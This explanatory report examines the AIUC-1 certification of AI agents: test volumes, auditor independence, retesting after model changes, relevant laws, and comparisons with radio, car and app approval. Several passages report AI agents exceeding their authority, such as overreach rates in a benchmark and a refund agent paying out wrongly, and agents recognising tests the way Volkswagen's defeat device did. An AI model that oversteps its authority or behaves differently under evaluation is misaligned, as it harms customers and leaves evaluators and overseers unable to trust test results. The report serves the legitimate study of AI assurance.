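AIUC-1 has 51 requirements in six groups: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Companies meet them through 130 controls, of which half are mandatory and the rest are optional, depending on what the agent does. This description comes from *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, which Limebear wrote for ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate.

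The first AIUC-1 assessment usually takes four to eight weeks. Sigman (2026), a manager at the audit firm Schellman, describes four steps in *What is AIUC-1*. AIUC compares the company's policies and safeguards with the standard, works with the company to fix any gaps, and then runs technical tests on the agent for problems such as leaked data and unsafe tool calls. Finally, an auditor reviews the evidence. Fin, a company that sells customer-service agents, allows up to ten weeks in its *AIUC-1 Certification*.

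AIUC tests the system in production, which avoids some of the differences between a test copy and the real product. However, a test of the refund agent could move real money unless the shop set up a dummy account.

Sensiba, an accounting firm that AIUC has accredited as an auditor, reviews an agent's code, configuration and logs (Sensiba, 2026). BSI offers only an audit of a company's policies, processes and other operational controls (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). Accounts differ on who decides whether to issue the certificate. Schellman (2026) describes AIUC as issuing it, while Limebear says the auditor decides.

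### How many tests, and of what

The number of tests varies a great deal between certificates:

| Certificate holder | What AIUC tested | Tests | Tests for 30,000 agents at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Voice agents | 5,835 | 175 million |
| UiPath | A suite of automation products | More than 2,000 | More than 60 million |
| KPMG | One internal agent platform | More than 900 | More than 27 million |

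If each agent needed about 5,000 runs, testing 30,000 agents would take 150 million runs, nearly 17 times as many as the reference programme. At the average price of $1.84 a run, that would cost about $276 million. Four full rounds of testing a year would take 600 million runs. The real cost could be much lower. Sensiba says the technical evaluation includes thousands of adversarial prompts, and answering one prompt may take far fewer tokens than completing a long task.

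Even 5,835 tests give limited evidence about any one risk. ElevenLabs' tests covered 14 risk categories, or about 417 tests each if AIUC divided them evenly. If a category had no failures, the upper limit on its failure rate would still be about 0.7 per cent.

Neither ElevenLabs nor KPMG discloses what share of tests concern autonomy. In Limebear's summary, three of the 51 requirements plainly deal with actions an agent should not take: preventing unauthorised actions, restricting unsafe tool calls, and having a third party test those restrictions. Others would help, such as logging what the agent does and passing risky outputs to a person. The summary mentions deceptive outputs but not agents that copy themselves or continue after being told to stop.

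KPMG (2026) says its tests covered made-up facts, risky subjects, unsafe content and prompt injection, among other things. Much of this concerns attacks or bad answers rather than the ordinary work pressure that led to more overreach in AuthorizationBench.

### How many agents hold the certificate

At least ten companies hold the certificate, according to company announcements. KPMG lists Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable alongside itself. UiPath, Fieldguide (2026), ElevenLabs and ElevenLabs' customer Immobiliare.it have also announced certificates, and the accounting software company BlackLine followed in November (Bramwell, 2026). The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced in June that companies in its public register of cloud and AI providers can add the certificate to their entries, which should make certificates easier to find.

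One certificate can cover several products, so the number of certificates is not the number of agents under the configuration rule. UiPath's certificate, for example, covers a suite that includes a document-processing product, an assistant and a product called Agents. Customers also build their own agents with such a platform, and tests of the supplier's examples would not cover every one.

If each assessment takes four to eight weeks and 30,000 are spread evenly over a year, between 2,300 and 4,600 would be under way at any time. Shared platforms could reduce the work. Limebear reports that companies building on ElevenLabs' platform start with up to 75 per cent of the requirements already met. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property website, obtained its certificate in four weeks, and setting up the tests took less than two hours of engineering time. At two hours per agent, connecting 30,000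 agents to the tests would take about 36 full-time staff, compared with 144 at a day per agent. The reported figures come from a supplier and cover agents on its own platform, and an agent with unusual tools would probably take longer.

### Who chooses the agent and who checks the checkers

The company seeking a certificate decides what AIUC will test. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". The company can therefore choose the agent, its tools, the data it reaches and the setting in which it works. It could have an agent that can refund up to £100 certified, then sell a shop a version that can refund up to £10,000. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered. Sigman says that companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest, which would make this choice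 less worrying.

The vendor also chooses the auditor. Audit firms want repeat business, and Zeltser warns that this can affect how closely they examine the evidence. A vendor that expects difficult questions from one firm can hire another. A large programme could assign auditors at random and pay them from a common fund, so that no auditor's income would depend on pleasing a particular vendor.

Another organization usually oversees auditors. For ISO 42001, an international standard for how companies manage AI, an outside accreditation body checks the firms that issue certificates. AIUC, by contrast, accredits the auditors for its own standard. After giving Sensiba provisional accreditation, AIUC checked its work by observing its audit of the customer-service company Cresta. But an auditor who followed AIUC's requirements perfectly would not reveal whether those requirements were too weak.

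*AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in October the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) partnered with AIUC on an assurance certification covering the business risks of AI systems and agents. The AICPA has experience supervising such work because it governs SOC 2, a widely used audit of how companies protect data. Two weeks after the partnership, Sensiba still described AIUC as the accrediting body.

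Zeltser's most serious objection is that AIUC combines so many roles. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. According to Sigman, before AIUC tests a company, it also helps the company fix the gaps it finds. Zeltser compares the arrangement to the credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

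AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would fall on AIUC. This is reasonable, but the strength of the incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC pays. The Next Web's *Lovable’s answer to enterprise AI risk is an insurance policy from Lloyd’s* reports that the cover comes through Lloyd's of London, an insurance market where other firms may carry much of the risk. Even if they do, AIUC would have trouble finding insurers after a run of large claims. The incentive is weaker for harm that nobody claims for, such as thousands of small overpayments that a shop never notices.

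### Retesting by date or after a change

Suppliers now release new models every few weeks, so an agent can get a new model long before its certificate expires, which makes it a different agent under the configuration rule.

Suppose the shop changes its refund agent every two months, starting six weeks after certification. A yearly test would cover only those first six weeks. With tests every three months, the agent would spend about four months of the year in a configuration that had been tested. The third and sixth configurations would be replaced before anyone tested them.

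| When the evaluator tests | Rounds of tests in the first year | Months in a tested configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 1 | 1.5 |
| Every three months | 4 | 4 |
| After each change, with the agent still in use | 7 | 9 |
| Before each change takes effect | 7 | 12 |

The last two rows assume that a round takes two weeks. If the agent keeps working during a round, customers use an untested configuration six times a year. If the shop waits for the result before making each change, customers never use an untested configuration, but every improvement arrives two weeks late. Repairs for dangerous faults would be delayed too, so emergency repairs would need an exception. Repeating the whole AIUC-1 assessment after each change would be impractical, because it takes eight weeks and would finish just as the next change arrived.

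At seven full rounds for each product, the reference programme could cover only about 4,300 products.

A shorter test for smaller changes would save much of this work. Suppose the six changes are two new models, one new tool, one higher payment limit and two edits to the instructions. The evaluator might repeat all 300 runs for each new model, but do only 60 for the new tool, 60 for the new limit and 30 for each edit. Including the 300 runs of the first test, the total would be 1,080, about half of the 2,100 that seven full rounds would take.

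Small edits can have large effects, but 30 runs would usually reveal them. If an edit raised the rate of misbehaviour to 17.1 per cent, as removing the statement of scope did for Claude Code, 30 runs would have a 99.6 per cent chance of showing the misbehaviour at least once. They would probably not reveal an edit that caused one dangerous payment in 1,000.

Testing after a change works only if someone reports the change. An operator may not know that its supplier has switched models, and may be tempted to call a major revision a minor one. Tests on fixed dates can catch these changes. They can also catch unchanged agents that have fallen behind improved attacks, since AIUC may update its standard every quarter. A programme therefore needs retests both after changes and on fixed dates, with a few on dates the operator cannot predict.

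Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. A buyer should also ask which model version those results cover.

### What lawmakers require

Lawmakers in the European Union, China and California have addressed the assessment of AI systems, but none of the measures described below would require an outside body to test every agent.

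The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring tests of individual agents. It places most of its testing duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, a category that depends largely on what a system is for. An agent that screens job applicants would usually qualify, but the refund agent probably would not. Once the high-risk rules take effect, providers will have to test these systems against measures and thresholds chosen in advance before putting them on the market, though the Act does not set a number of test runs.

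Before the sale, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the sensitive uses the Act lists, including recruitment, the provider does this assessment itself. Some systems that identify people from their faces or other bodily features need an outside assessor, and some AI systems inside products that already require outside approval, such as certain medical devices, need one too.

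The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". If a system continues to learn in use, a change that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment may not require a new one. Certificates from outside bodies can last up to four years for the listed uses and five for AI in regulated products. For an agent that gets a new model every two months, the definition of a substantial modification will matter far more than the expiry date.

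China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public. Providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. The national regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. The reference programme would cover 30,000 agents a year, about 126 times the number of services registered in 2024.

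A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee explains how to test these services. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions. Assessors draw at least 1,000, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer. These are static tests of content. A service can pass with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, which may be workable for a chatbot's wording but would be useless for an agent that makes payments.

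China has a simpler route for applications that call an already registered model. Their providers register with a local office, and they registered 105 applications this way in 2024. This avoids repeated tests of the same model, but tests of the model alone cannot cover a payment tool that an application adds.

Two California bills from 2025 concern the people who would check AI systems. The 2025 text of SB 813 proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI systems. Certification would be voluntary, but certified developers would have a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. This would give developers a reason to seek a certificate, but also to choose the most lenient certifier, so the certificates' reliability would depend heavily on how strictly the state supervised the organisations. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency. It would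 also give people a way to report misconduct and limit auditors' conflicts of interest. The bill would address part of Zeltser's complaint, but it wouldn't require anyone to test an agent.

### How other products reach high volumes

Regulators and companies already approve very large numbers of products by sharing the work among private testers, testing one example of each design, or giving each product only a short review.

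#### Radio equipment

A company usually needs certification under Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rules to sell a phone or other radio transmitter in the United States. The manufacturer pays an accredited laboratory to measure the device's radio emissions, and a private certification body reviews the results and grants approval, so the FCC does not test most devices itself. Outside accreditation bodies check the laboratories' competence, and the FCC can withdraw its recognition from a laboratory or certification body. The system can grow by adding laboratories, without a matching increase in FCC staff.

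The FCC's filing requirements also depend on the kind of change. A manufacturer doesn't have to file anything for a change that does not worsen the device's measured performance. If performance gets worse but stays within the limits, the manufacturer must submit new measurements. Raising the device's rated maximum power requires a new certification. A similar rule for agents could allow a spelling correction without review, require a short test for a new read-only tool, and require a full assessment for a higher payment limit.

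Certification bodies also retest about 5 per cent of the products they approve. If the reference programme rechecked 5 per cent of its agents with 300 runs each, it would need 450,000 extra runs, costing about $830,000 at the average price. The rechecks would give operators some reason not to change an agent after its first evaluation.

The comparison fails mainly because a radio has a few properties that a laboratory can measure precisely. If one phone stays within the power limit, another of the same design probably will too, in any country and whoever owns it. An agent's behaviour depends on what customers write to it, and engineers have no instrument like a power meter to measure its tendency to exceed its authority. The laboratory also knows in advance which radio frequencies to check, whereas an evaluator may not have thought of the situation that makes an agent fail.

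#### Cars

European regulators approve a type of car rather than every car. An approval authority, usually with help from a technical service, tests examples of the type. The manufacturer can then build thousands of cars to the same design and declare that each one matches it. The authority checks that the factory keeps to the design, and a large enough design change requires an extension of the approval or a new one.

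EU countries also check cars after sale. Each country must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 registered there the year before. With so few tests, type approval depends heavily on cars of the same type being alike.

Copies of an agent are in one way more alike than cars of the same model, because software can be copied exactly. One approval could therefore cover 10,000 instances of the refund agent, at least until their stored notes made them diverge. It could not cover the agent in 10,000 shops that had each given it different tools and instructions.

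The diesel scandal of 2015 showed how a product can defeat a predictable test. Volkswagen had equipped about 11 million cars worldwide with software that detected the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and applied the full pollution controls only then. On the road, some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. European regulators later added emissions tests on public roads.

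Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. The evaluator still faces a similar problem, because retesting under the same recognisable conditions will give the same misleading result every year.

#### Apps

Apple's App Store review handles by far the largest numbers. Apple reported reviewing about 7.7 million submissions in 2024, roughly 21,000 a day, and rejecting more than 1.9 million. The submissions include updates as well as new apps, so Apple already reviews a product each time its developer submits a new version.

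Apple combines automated screening of apps with human review. In 2021, it said that more than 500 people reviewed about 100,000 app submissions a week. That is about 200 per person, or about 12 minutes per submission in a 40-hour week. At that speed, four full-time staff could review 30,000 agents a year. They could check whether an agent's description matched its permissions and whether it had a working stop button, but could not read even one long transcript per agent. Such a review would help choose which agents to test, but would provide almost no evidence about rare failures.

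Unlike an independent certifier, Apple also controls the usual way of installing apps on an iPhone, so developers cannot easily ignore a rejection, and Apple can remove an app that causes trouble later. By contrast, an operator of an AI agent can connect a model to a payment system without going through any store. Large model suppliers and companies that host agents could impose similar checks on their customers, though an operator with its own copy of a model's weights could avoid the checks.

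Many apps also do much the same thing each time a user presses the same button, so a reviewer can learn something from a few minutes' use. The refund agent could handle a dozen claims correctly in those 12 minutes, then wrongly pay the next customer who mentioned a manager.
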